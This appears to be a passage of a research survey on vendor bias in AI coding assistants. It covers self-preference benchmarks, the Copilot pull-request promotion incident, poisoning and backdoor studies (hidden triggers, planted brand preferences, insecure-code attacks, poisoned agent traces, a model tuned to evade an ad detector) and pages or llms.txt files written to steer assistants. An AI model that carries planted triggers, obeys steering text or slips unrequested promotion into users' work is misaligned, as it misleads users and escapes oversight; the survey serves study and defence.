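Adding a list of options to the prompt eliminated Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference in single answers but had no effect on it in agent runs. The list increased Nova Pro's bias in single answers and cut it by 40 points in agent runs. Single-answer scores rose with the list for six of the ten models. Anyone hoping to fix the problem this way would have to test it on their own model and harness first.

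A list can increase a model's bias toward its own company's service by mentioning that service. Working as an agent, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored exactly zero on a plain request and +6.5 when the list included Alibaba's services. IBM's models showed a similar rise in single answers. Few publicly available programs use these companies' services, so the models may not suggest them unprompted.

When Catal and colleagues left the model's own company off the list, that company's pick rate in agent runs fell from 34.9% to 0.7%, although the model was still free to use it. Agents also picked their own company 67.3% of the time when it was listed first, but 30.2% when it was listed last. In single answers, the order had no consistent effect. The main test used a random order, so this doesn't undermine the scores above, but the 37-point gap is about as large as the biggest bias in the study.

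### What the scores leave open

Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent. They counted the services that appear in finished code, and a deliberate preference would produce the same counts as an accidental one. For instance, Google might train Gemini on more Google documentation and example code than other companies use for their models, because that material is readily available to it. That would probably raise Gemini's use of Google Cloud even if no one at Google had considered cloud sales.

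The services also differ in popularity, maturity and what exactly they do. The control models correct for this only if they respond to those differences in the same way as the affiliated models, and the disagreement among the control models shows that models don't always respond alike. Errors in counting are a smaller concern. The researchers identified services by keywords, and their method matched human labels on 397 of 400 samples, though they had refined it using those same samples.

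The models are also getting old. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.4 to the GPT-6 family, and the scores may not carry over, because two models from one company can differ a lot.

### What a maker can set directly

An assistant's maker can change a model's choices without retraining it. The maker also writes the system prompt, so it could list approved services there and put its own first. In VIBench's agent runs, moving a company from last to first place in a list more than doubled how often it was picked, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect. That list was in the user's request, however, and one in the system prompt might work better or worse.

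Makers rarely publish everything they build into an assistant, but in March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched it for vendor names and found more than 120 companies. Many of the names are there for dull reasons. One part of the program recognizes the format of various vendors' access keys so that it can keep them out of a team's shared notes, and another records which platform a session is running on. Other parts do give certain vendors an advantage:

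| Feature in the leaked code | Who benefits | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Short display of results from 489 named tools | Makers of listed MCP servers, such as GitHub and Grafana | Tidy summaries in place of long raw output |
| Connections that run through Anthropic's own servers | Slack, PubMed and four Google products | A "Connect" button, with no local setup |
| 89 preapproved entries for documentation sites | Vercel, Netlify, AWS, Google Cloud and many free projects | Probably nothing |
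| Suggestions to install a plugin | Vercel, and Anthropic's own design plugin | A visible tip |

Ong and Vikati write that none of this changes which tools Claude recommends, but they read the code without running an experiment, and parts of their article suggest otherwise. They explain that the agent can fetch a preapproved site without being given a link, even while deciding what to recommend, but normally needs the user to paste in a link to any other site. If so, the list gives some vendors a better chance to make their case. Ong and Vikati advise vendors, so they also have a reason to make a place on these lists sound valuable.

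Still, the list can't have much effect on which tools Claude Code picks. Claude Code favours Resend, Railway and Drizzle, none of which has a preapproved site, and its newer models rarely pick Redux or Prisma, which both have one. Most entries are standard references for languages and frameworks, and the list is implemented as a security measure that limits the pages the agent may open on its own.

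The Vercel tip is closer to promotion. Claude Code shows it when a project contains a Vercel settings file or the developer uses Vercel's command-line program, and the leaked version had no such tip for any other outside vendor. But these developers already use Vercel, and they can see the suggestion. The tip may make them less likely to leave, but it doesn't win Vercel customers who would otherwise have chosen Netlify.

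The hosted connections are perhaps the most valuable favour on the list. A developer can connect Slack with a click, while a rival's server may need a local installation and a set of keys. This affects which services end up connected without changing the model's preferences, and an assistant can only call the tools it has been given. Ong and Vikati found no instruction in the code to prefer one vendor's product over another's, but a leak of the program around the model doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model itself.

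### When the tool and the model have different owners

These interests can change quickly, as they did at Cursor. For years Cursor was an independent company whose coding tool offered models from several makers. In July 2026 it announced that it had helped train Grok 4.5, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion on August 14 and by early December had renamed the tool Grok Build, after its own models.

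The purchase soon affected which models developers could expect to use. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on November 12. It said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on December 2. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and the agreement includes stronger protections around how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

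Grok Build also supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). This is better for users than a tool that offers only Grok, but SpaceX runs the harness, so it controls the system prompt and the tools whichever model the user selects. SpaceX also chooses the default model, and it now has a reason to prefer its own. This gives SpaceX the opportunity to favour particular vendors, but it isn't evidence that SpaceX has done so.

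But it makes bias harder to trace. VIBench assigns each model to a company, which works well when a researcher runs the model in a neutral harness. In a product like Grok Build, a skewed choice could come from the model's maker, the tool's owner or a partner of either. A researcher would need to vary the model and the harness separately to distinguish these sources.

### Advertising in GitHub Copilot's pull requests

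In late March 2026, the developer Zach Manson complained that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, had added a promotional message to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code with a description for colleagues to review. Windows Central (2026) reports that someone on Manson's team had asked Copilot to correct a typo. Copilot corrected it, but also inserted the message into the description, promoting its own coding agent and Raycast, a productivity app.

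TechSpot (2026) reports that a search of GitHub found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical text, and that similar messages promoted other tools. The editing bothered Manson more than the promotion. He hadn't known that Copilot could change other people's descriptions, and he couldn't think of a good reason why it should.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, calls these messages "tips". It switched them off within hours and said a programming error had made a tip for Copilot's coding agent appear "in the wrong context". Windows Latest (2026) found some support for this explanation. Copilot used to respond to a request for changes by opening its own pull request, but on March 24 GitHub announced that people could now have it work directly in theirs. Tips meant for Copilot's pull requests could easily have begun appearing in other people's because of this change.

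The error caused the tips to appear in other people's pull requests, but GitHub had deliberately put them in Copilot's own. Heise online reports that GitHub's Tim Rogers admitted this was the wrong judgement call.

Nobody has shown that anyone paid for the messages. *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected* (Herter, 2026) reports that Raycast denied any joint marketing arrangement with Microsoft, and that GitHub said it has no plans to introduce advertisements on its platform. The messages may not have been advertisements in the strict sense, but they at least partly promoted Copilot, which GitHub sells, and the developers who objected had not asked for them.

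The tips were easy to see, which is how Manson's team caught them, and there is no sign that they changed the code Copilot wrote. A promise to keep advertisements off the platform covers messages like these, but it would not stop an assistant from quietly choosing a partner's email service, because no advertisement would appear.

Even a visible tip can have unintended effects. Claude Code keeps plugin hints away from the model, but Copilot's tips stayed in pull requests, which coding assistants also read. Claude Code's leaked source, for example, names several tools for reading them. An assistant that opened one of the 11,000 affected pull requests would have had a recommendation for Raycast in its context window. Where Copilot had edited a developer's own description, the recommendation would have appeared under that developer's name, even though the developer hadn't written it.

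## Changing a preference through training data

Copilot's tips appeared in public pull requests, which AI companies may collect as training data. Text that a model is trained on can affect people who never open the page it came from, and the model's developer can't simply delete its influence afterwards. But a single page is a tiny part of the training data, and developers train the model further after it has learned from the web, which may weaken the page's effect.

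### How a preference forms

A model's maker first trains it on web text and public code (pretraining). The maker then usually trains it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference optimization), and on tasks where its output is scored (reinforcement learning).

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. When asked to name a brand, the models mostly gave the market leader, such as Chrome for browsers. When asked to recommend brands and then pick one, they favoured a different brand in 26 of the 42, such as Firefox instead of Chrome.

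To find out where this difference comes from, Parikh used three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked some brands with advice. Tulu 3 completed a sentence recommending a good browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. Parikh then gave every copy the same short lists and measured how strongly it preferred the brand that the 102 models usually pick over the famous one. Supervised fine-tuning changed this preference by six points at most. Preference optimization raised it by 11, 16 and 24 points in the three models, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

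These brands hardly appear in the preference data. Among 260,000 pairs used for one of the models, the preferred answer to a relevant request named the favoured brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that judged the answers. GPT-4o judged the answers for Tulu 3, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. However, Parikh had to measure those recommendations with a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging.

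If Parikh is right, one company's model can pass a preference for a product to another company's model, even if no training example names the product and nobody intended it. Searching the training data for the vendor's name would then miss the cause. But most of the brands were consumer brands, none of the questions asked for code, and the three open models share much of their training recipe, so preferences for packages may not transfer the same way.

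### Who can add material at each stage

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages and public code | Anyone who publishes a page or code, or comments on someone else's page |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | The maker, its contractors, and authors of public datasets |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of answers | The same groups, and the people or models that judge the answers |
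| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at tasks, with scores | The maker, and suppliers of the tasks and practice environments |

Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to reach, while the model's maker has the most control over the later stages. *JU-NLP at Touché*, an entry in a 2025 research competition, suggests what a maker could do in those later stages. It fine-tuned a model to work promotion into its answers smoothly enough to evade an advertisement detector, and the model did this better than the general models used for comparison.

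Parikh found that models favour their makers' own assistants. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But the preference didn't extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

### Honest publishing, disguised promotion and hidden triggers

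A vendor can publish a lot of honest material under its own name, such as documentation, tutorials and example projects. Training on this material can lead a coding assistant to prefer the vendor's products. People who read the pages know who wrote them, but the assistant's users can't see where the preference came from, and they can't reliably find out by asking the model.

Disguised promotion hides who wrote it, for example by posting large numbers of comments across the web that seem to come from satisfied customers. Like honest publishing, it is meant to change how assistants answer ordinary requests.

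Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for many open training sets. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The researchers replaced comments with their own text in their copies of the pages, then ran standard tools to extract and filter the text. The inserted comments survived extraction on 71.9% of these pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters:

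0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about one attempt in 750 would succeed. Even 0.13% of the archive's pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a large open training set. The true rate may be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, many of which block spam, and other makers use different filters. They also tested automated web advertisements, which don't get in because the crawler saves the page without the advertisement's text.

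A hidden trigger is meant to change a model's behavior only when a chosen phrase appears. This suits sabotage better than promoting a vendor, because people who ask an assistant to add email to an app won't happen to type that phrase.

### The 250-document study

The best-known result about triggers comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, and trained every configuration three times.

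They then compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant more documents to attack a larger model, at least within this range of sizes.

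Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model, whereas measuring an attack on code usually requires fine-tuning first. The company also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as planting flaws in code, which earlier work found harder to achieve.

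### Why a lasting preference is harder to plant

The 250 web pages that can teach a model to respond to a secret phrase may not be enough to make an assistant prefer a particular email vendor. The phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so little else competes with the planted pages, whereas requests to send email appear in a vast amount of honest text and code that points to other vendors. Later training also directly shapes how the model answers ordinary questions, but it is unlikely to include a phrase that only the attacker knows.

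Graf and colleagues directly tested whether a preference lasts. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model preferred the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did. The dose is the share of the pretraining text that favoured the promoted company.

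| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% dose | Pretrained, 0.1% dose | Fine-tuned, 0.001% dose | Fine-tuned, 0.1% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The promotion clearly worked in pretraining, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the largest model. Triggers seem to survive later training better. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) showed that a gibberish trigger could persist through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

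For preferences too, the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, so 0.01% of the data for their 65-million-parameter model and 0.001% for their 709-million-parameter model both come to a little under 300,000 tokens. The shifts before fine-tuning were similar, at +9.5 and +11.1 points.

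By the same arithmetic, the smallest dose for the 1.3-billion model was about 520,000 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted in their web test averaged 37.5 words, so that dose is roughly 10,000 comments. If one attempt in 750 succeeds, somebody would have to post nearly 8 million comments to gain 2.3 points in a small fine-tuned model. A little-known vendor with few competitors might need fewer, but writing good documentation looks like a better investment.

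### From insecure suggestions to coding agents

Research on poisoning code models began with security settings. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked models that suggest how to finish a line of code. Their files paired a common programming decision, such as which encryption mode to use, with an insecure option. For most attacks they prepared 800 to 2,400 of these files, then either added them to the training data or fine-tuned the model on them directly.

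In one case, direct fine-tuning raised the probability that a GPT-2-based model gave the insecure mode from 3.8% to 100%. The researchers could also limit the effect to a single project's files. In other projects, the model became less likely than before to suggest the insecure mode, so a test on unrelated projects would have missed the attack.

This attack is closer to vendor steering than the one in the gibberish study, because its trigger is a decision programmers make all the time. An attacker could try to replace one email package with another in the same way, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test that. Their models were also tiny by current standards and had none of the later training that assistants now receive.

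Most later work has continued to focus on insecure code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that hid insecure examples in the comments that document code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examines an attack that has no trigger and replaces safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job. The paper calls finding such samples an open challenge. *Poison with Style* (2026) targets five classes of vulnerability. A planted preference for a legitimate vendor would probably be even harder to find, because the planted code would have nothing wrong with it.

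With agents, the planted behaviour can be an action. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested the poisoning of records of agents completing tasks, which developers use to train new agents. In a web-browsing test, 454 poisoned samples, or 1% of the training set, produced a trigger that worked 99.1% of the time. The study also considered attackers who don't touch the dataset but tamper with the environment where agents produce these records. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents are harder to compromise than chat models. Its attack requires control of the fine-tuning.

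### Training in a brand

Several experiments have planted a brand in the later stages of training, where datasets are much smaller but doses make up a larger share of the data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) altered between 1% and 10% of the fine-tuning examples so that models would mention a brand in their answers. Larger models learned to do this more readily. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the smallest dose in pretraining also affected larger models more, but those models then lost more of the effect in the clean fine-tuning that followed.

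Preference data can have a strong but unreliable effect. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the share of replies that mentioned Cola rose from 8.1% to 100% over three rounds of training in one set of results, but only from 3.9% to 7.6% in another. *PoisonBench* (2024) planted mentions of Tesla and other names, and found that in one small model their frequency grew roughly exponentially with the share of poisoned data. Tests with small amounts of poisoned data could therefore lead researchers to underestimate the danger of larger amounts.

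An experiment with an image generator shows that training data can tie an everyday word to a brand. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) added 500 copies of Pepsi pictures, labelled only "cola", to a fine-tuning set based on 100,000 captioned images. After the third pass through the data, most images generated for "cola" carried a logo resembling Pepsi's.

Attackers can also alter only the worked reasoning in some training examples, leaving the questions and correct final answers unchanged. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) showed that altering reasoning this way in one subject could change a model's recommendations in another. For instance, altered reasoning on organic chemistry questions could lead a model to promote a product when someone asked about online privacy. The attack reached success rates above 70%, and its goals included inserting advertisements into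 answers and security flaws into code.

The altered datasets also raised the models' scores on standard reasoning tests by 10% to 15%, which would encourage developers to use the data. Automated checks of the reasoning caught many altered samples, but only by rejecting a lot of clean ones.

The attack works only if a developer chooses the altered dataset. That is plausible for small open models, since one popular reasoning dataset is downloaded 76,000 times a month. However, the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and a big company that produces and checks its own training examples would be harder to attack this way.

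### Memory against web search

A preference in the weights would matter less if assistants always looked up the current options. Akshay Chugh traced 12 sessions in which Claude Code chose an email provider, and the traces suggest that the model's memory can outweigh a web search. Twelve sessions about one kind of product can't show how often this happens.

In a spot check, Parikh similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 42 brand questions from memory, even though it could search the web. But short questions about running shoes may not seem to need a search, and Armature found that Claude Code searched in about 30% of its coding sessions.

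Amplifying found that Claude Code listed the email vendor Postmark as an alternative 33 times but never made it the main choice in 102 email picks. The model could already name Postmark, so more publicity alone might not have helped. In Armature's sessions, by contrast, agents regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun after reading about the limits of Mailgun's free plan. The two studies used different prompts and agents, but they suggest that a search can override a model's learned preference when it turns up a concrete drawback. Planted pages describing such drawbacks could therefore shift sales from one vendor to another.

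### When generated code becomes training data

Assistants also add to the training data when users publish code written with them. This could drive the rich-get-richer loop that Gu and colleagues describe.

Researchers have measured the early part of this loop and found that assistants have strong default preferences and that much of their code becomes public. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python and applied it to 80 million GitHub contributions. They estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors by December 2024. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified more than 300,000 changes by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public repositories, and the number of changes rose sharply from mid-2025.

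The later links are mostly inferred. Makers rarely disclose how much generated code they collect or filter out, and no study described here has followed a package from one model's output into the next model's preferences. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) notes that generative models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare patterns unless fresh human data or an outside quality check corrects them. If this applied to packages, the least-used ones would disappear first. But programmers edit and reject code before they publish it, which may provide some of that correction.

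Some evidence also counts against a simple self-reinforcing loop. Daniotti and colleagues found that the average US level of AI use was associated with a 2.2% increase in the new packages a developer tried. This doesn't rule out concentration, since each developer could try more packages while everyone converges on the same ones. Amplifying found that Resend's share of Claude Code's email picks fell from 62.7% in its first study to 52% with Claude Fable 5, whereas a self-reinforcing preference should have grown.

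If the loop works, it would also preserve the results of steering. Suppose a vendor covertly gets assistants to use its package in thousands of public projects. The resulting code is real and works, so a filter for planted text would be unlikely to remove it, and the next models could learn the preference even after the vendor had stopped steering.

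## Writing documentation and web pages to be picked by assistants

A vendor that rewrites its website can influence an assistant the same day, without waiting for a new model. But the rewrite works only if the assistant finds the page, reads it and changes its choice as a result. Most research on generative engine optimization (GEO) has tested only what happens once the page is in the model's context, mostly with shopping or general questions rather than coding requests.

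### From a search to a choice

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an assistant that searches the web usually answers a request. A model turns the request into several simpler queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each. A model may then summarize the pages before another model writes an answer with citations. A coding agent can follow the same steps but install a package instead of writing an answer, and the user may then never see which pages it relied on.

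How a vendor gets into this sequence depends on the route. Claude Code's built-in web search works from public pages, so a vendor can get in through documentation, tutorials, price lists or comparisons. A direct fetch involves no ranking, so the agent needs the page's address from somewhere else, such as the user or a project file. The other routes depend on what the user has set up. Ong found that Claude Code recognizes search services from Exa, Perplexity, Tavily and Firecrawl if the user installs them, and each may rank vendors differently. An agent with a browser can also get past a login page and see the product itself.

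Searching can help the user. On March 31, 2026, news broke that attackers had compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package. An assistant could only have known to avoid Axios that day by searching. Ong read Claude Code's program but didn't observe live traffic, so he can't say how often it takes each route.

Search habits also affect which pages an assistant sees. According to Pinggy, Codex limited nine in ten of its searches in Armature's study to particular trusted sites. That probably helps vendors the model can already name and makes it harder for newcomers and independent reviewers to appear. Being read doesn't always help a vendor. In several sessions, the agents rejected Supabase, which could do the job, because its price covered bundled features the project didn't need.

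### The first GEO experiments

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for testing. For each query, they took the top five Google results, edited one at random, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer from all five.

They measured a page's visibility by counting the words in the sentences that cite it, with more weight on earlier sentences:

V = Σ |s| e^(−p(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The numerator sums over the sentences that cite the page, and the denominator sums over the whole answer. Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, p(s) is its position and n is the number of sentences. In an answer with four equally long sentences, a page cited in the first scores about 2.1 times as much as a page cited in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the pages' shares of each answer added up to 100%.

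Without any editing, the chosen page's share averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, making the writing smoother to 24.7%, and adding references to sources to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with words from the query, an old trick for search engines, lowered its share to 17.7%. The other four edits (simpler language, technical terms, unusual words and a more authoritative tone) helped less. Quotations also came first on a second measure, which used GPT-3.5's ratings of qualities such as a citation's relevance and how likely the user was to click it. On Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, quotations raised the page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

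These gains are large, but taking up more of the answer doesn't guarantee that the assistant will choose the vendor's product. In Latent Space's tracker, npm came up in all 42 answers about package managers, but pnpm, a rival, was the first choice every time.

### What later tests found

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early the model cites a page or recommends a product, which is closer to a choice. It tested similar edits on more than 1,900 queries about retail goods, video games, books, news, debates and general topics. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and most edits moved retail products lower in the recommendations.

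The page's position in the model's input mattered far more than edits to the page. The best edit for retail products moved them up by an average of 0.36 places in GPT-4o-mini's recommendations, while putting the product first in the input moved it up by 2.77. Ordinary search ranking therefore still matters to vendors, because it affects which pages the assistant reads and in what order.

Those two studies gave the model the pages directly. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had current assistants open real web pages. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a public site. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price, and differed only in their descriptions and customer reviews. A script wrote the original from a template, and five GEO methods each produced a rewrite. The assistants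 then ranked the six versions, and the table shows how often each came first.

| Version | ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Gemini 3.6 Thinking | Grok (Expert mode) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |
| E-GEO | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| Added statistics | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Combined style edits | 2.5% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
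| AgenticGEO | 3.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

If the wording made no difference, each version would win about 17% of the time. CORE, a method from early 2026, won far more often on all three live assistants. It repeatedly revises its text according to how models rank the product. Its last rounds used ChatGPT's rankings, which gave it an advantage there, but it also won clearly on Gemini and Grok, whose rankings it hadn't used.

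Claude preferred the plain original and usually ranked CORE last, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Kimi all ranked CORE first. All four models read the text directly instead of opening the pages, so the difference probably comes from Claude rather than from how it received the text. A vendor that optimizes its pages for ChatGPT could make Claude Code less likely to recommend its product.

Real vendors may not gain as much as CORE did, for several reasons. The assistants received the pages' addresses, so the test didn't measure whether they would find the pages themselves. When ChatGPT received only the brand's page and had to open the products from there, CORE's win rate fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. The methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which a real vendor couldn't honestly do. The original page came from a template, so it may have been easier to beat than one written by a competent marketing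 team.

The Gemini result is also less reliable than it looks. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the links were shuffled, but only 23.8% and 28.8% in two tests with fixed orders, one the reverse of the other. On ChatGPT, the shuffled result fell between the two fixed ones. Link order alone seems unlikely to explain Gemini's much larger drop.

### Text written only to win a ranking

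Puerto and colleagues describe two early tests of text written only to change the ranking. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used an automated search to find text that makes a model start its answer with a particular product. Nestaas and colleagues (2024) added instructions to web pages that push a model to rank a competitor lower. Both studies showed that such manipulation is possible, but they were small. The first promoted two of ten invented coffee machines, and the second used 50 web pages with invented cameras, books and news. CORE comes closest to a later test on current models.

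Little of this work involves software. Puerto and colleagues included descriptions of video games from Steam, an online store, but only one of the three significant improvements occurred there. Kong and colleagues' example products are physical goods, such as a planter. Latent Space covers databases, testing tools and other developer products, but it only records what the models recommend and hasn't tested ways to change those recommendations. None of these experiments tested whether a coding agent installs a different package after reading an optimized page.

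### What vendors publish for agents

Companies that sell to developers are already writing documentation for assistants without waiting for that evidence. Stripe offers all of its documentation as plain text, which takes up less of the context window than a web page and includes material that the normal page hides in unopened tabs. Mysten Labs' *LLM Documentation* explains that each of the company's packages for Sui, a blockchain, contains documentation for coding agents. Those files arrive with the package, so they can't influence an agent's initial choice of it, but they can help the agent use it correctly.

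Many companies also publish an llms.txt file, which presents a website to AI systems. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed the format in 2024. It consists of a title, a short summary and lists of links with notes. According to specification.website, the proposal reached a second version in 2026 but is still not a ratified standard. A typical reason for using one, given in Mastercard's *Working with llms.txt*, is that an agent can get complete, current information from a single file.

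Companies' llms.txt files vary a lot. The blog rud.is checked 100 cybersecurity companies and found 35 real files. Ping Identity's file labels customer stories as marketing material that agents shouldn't use as technical guidance. Duo's file lists more than a thousand pages, nearly all of them documentation, while Avast's opens with a pitch for its free antivirus download.

Some files also contain instructions about what to recommend. Apideck quotes a section of Stripe's llms.txt that directs language models to use Stripe's Checkout Sessions and avoid its older Charges interface. This favours one Stripe product over another, not Stripe over a competitor, and most users would be glad to avoid outdated code. But the section also includes advice to move from PaymentIntents, another Stripe interface, to Checkout Sessions. That could lead an assistant to propose work the user didn't ask for.

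Smaller projects can be more open about wanting recommendations. RactoGateway's *LLM Discovery Guide* describes files meant to make the package easier for models to "find, index, and recommend accurately". Weavz's *LLM Resources* directs agents to a file containing the company's product positioning and "common recommendation answers". An agent can find the company's preferred answer there, while users may think the agent is answering independently.

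Articles in which a vendor compares its product with its rivals fit Ong's advice to publish pages that are easy to compare. They can save an agent several searches, but the vendor chooses the criteria. The agent's summary may also leave out whose website the article is on, which a person reading the article there could see.

Ong argues in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that documentation built for AI helps agents perform better, which leads to more recommendations. He names Stripe, Vercel and Supabase among the companies that publish it. But he also notes that Stripe appears very often in training data, so its success doesn't show that its documentation for agents leads assistants to recommend it.

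### Whether llms.txt changes recommendations

Most llms.txt files can't affect recommendations, because nothing reads them. In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) examined server records for 137,210 domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. About 38,000 of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. AI bots never requested llms.txt from domains that didn't have one, which suggests that they open the file only when a link or an instruction leads them to it.

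Coding agents are a partial exception, because Claude Code requested llms.txt files more often than any AI search or assistant bot. That fits the view of Google's John Mueller, who told site owners that llms.txt is not for search and called it a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read developer documentation. But all AI agents and the services that support them made only about 2,300 requests across the whole study, and agents don't necessarily use the files they request.

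Deda (2025), in *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?*, looked for a link between having an llms.txt file and how often AI systems cite a domain. About 10% of the nearly 300,000 domains studied had the file, and having it did not correlate with citation frequency. Removing this variable from a statistical model improved the model's predictions. Particular sites could still benefit, since a small effect for developer documentation could easily go undetected in a sample with thousands of sites whose files nobody opens.

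Airefs' *llms.txt doesn't make LLMs recommend your brand* describes a before-and-after comparison of ten sites by the publication Search Engine Land. The comparison also found no influence on recommendations. However, the results Airefs lists add up to eleven sites, so its account is at least partly wrong.

The most encouraging evidence for llms.txt comes from Puerto and colleagues. Their best edit for retail products and games was a summary modelled on the format, which improved the rank of 26.2% of retail products, worsened 12.8% and left 61.0% unchanged. But they put the summary at the top of each product's text, where the model was certain to receive it. A real llms.txt file sits at a separate address, and an agent that opens Stripe's has probably already decided to use Stripe. The file may influence which Stripe product the agent uses without winning Stripe new customers.

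None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a coding agent the same requests with and without access to a vendor's llms.txt and compare how often it picks that vendor.

### From documentation to disguised promotion

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that these files rarely contain open attempts to steer assistants. Of 584,107 files, 3,793 contained mild guidance, such as asking the model to focus on certain pages. Another 102, or about one in 5,700, contained promotional instructions, such as always recommending the publisher's product or never mentioning competitors. Only four contained actual attempts to override a model's instructions, and all four were apparently jokes, research or demonstrations by technically skilled people. The search used lists of phrases, so it would have missed unusual wording. Website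 software generated about two-thirds of the files from templates, and those publishers may never have thought about what to tell an assistant.

The practices run from ordinary documentation to text that people can't see:

| Practice | Example | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate documentation in a format that suits agents | Stripe's plain-text pages | The same facts on the normal page |
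| Instructions about the vendor's own products | Stripe's llms.txt | A public file that few users would open |
| Sales points prepared for agents | Weavz's recommendation answers | A public file that few users would open |
| Instructions to favour the vendor over competitors | The 102 files that Common Crawl found | A public file, but perhaps no sign of it in the assistant's answer |
| Invented evidence | Made-up statistics in a product description | The claim, but not that it is false |
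| Instructions hidden from people | The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found | Almost nothing |

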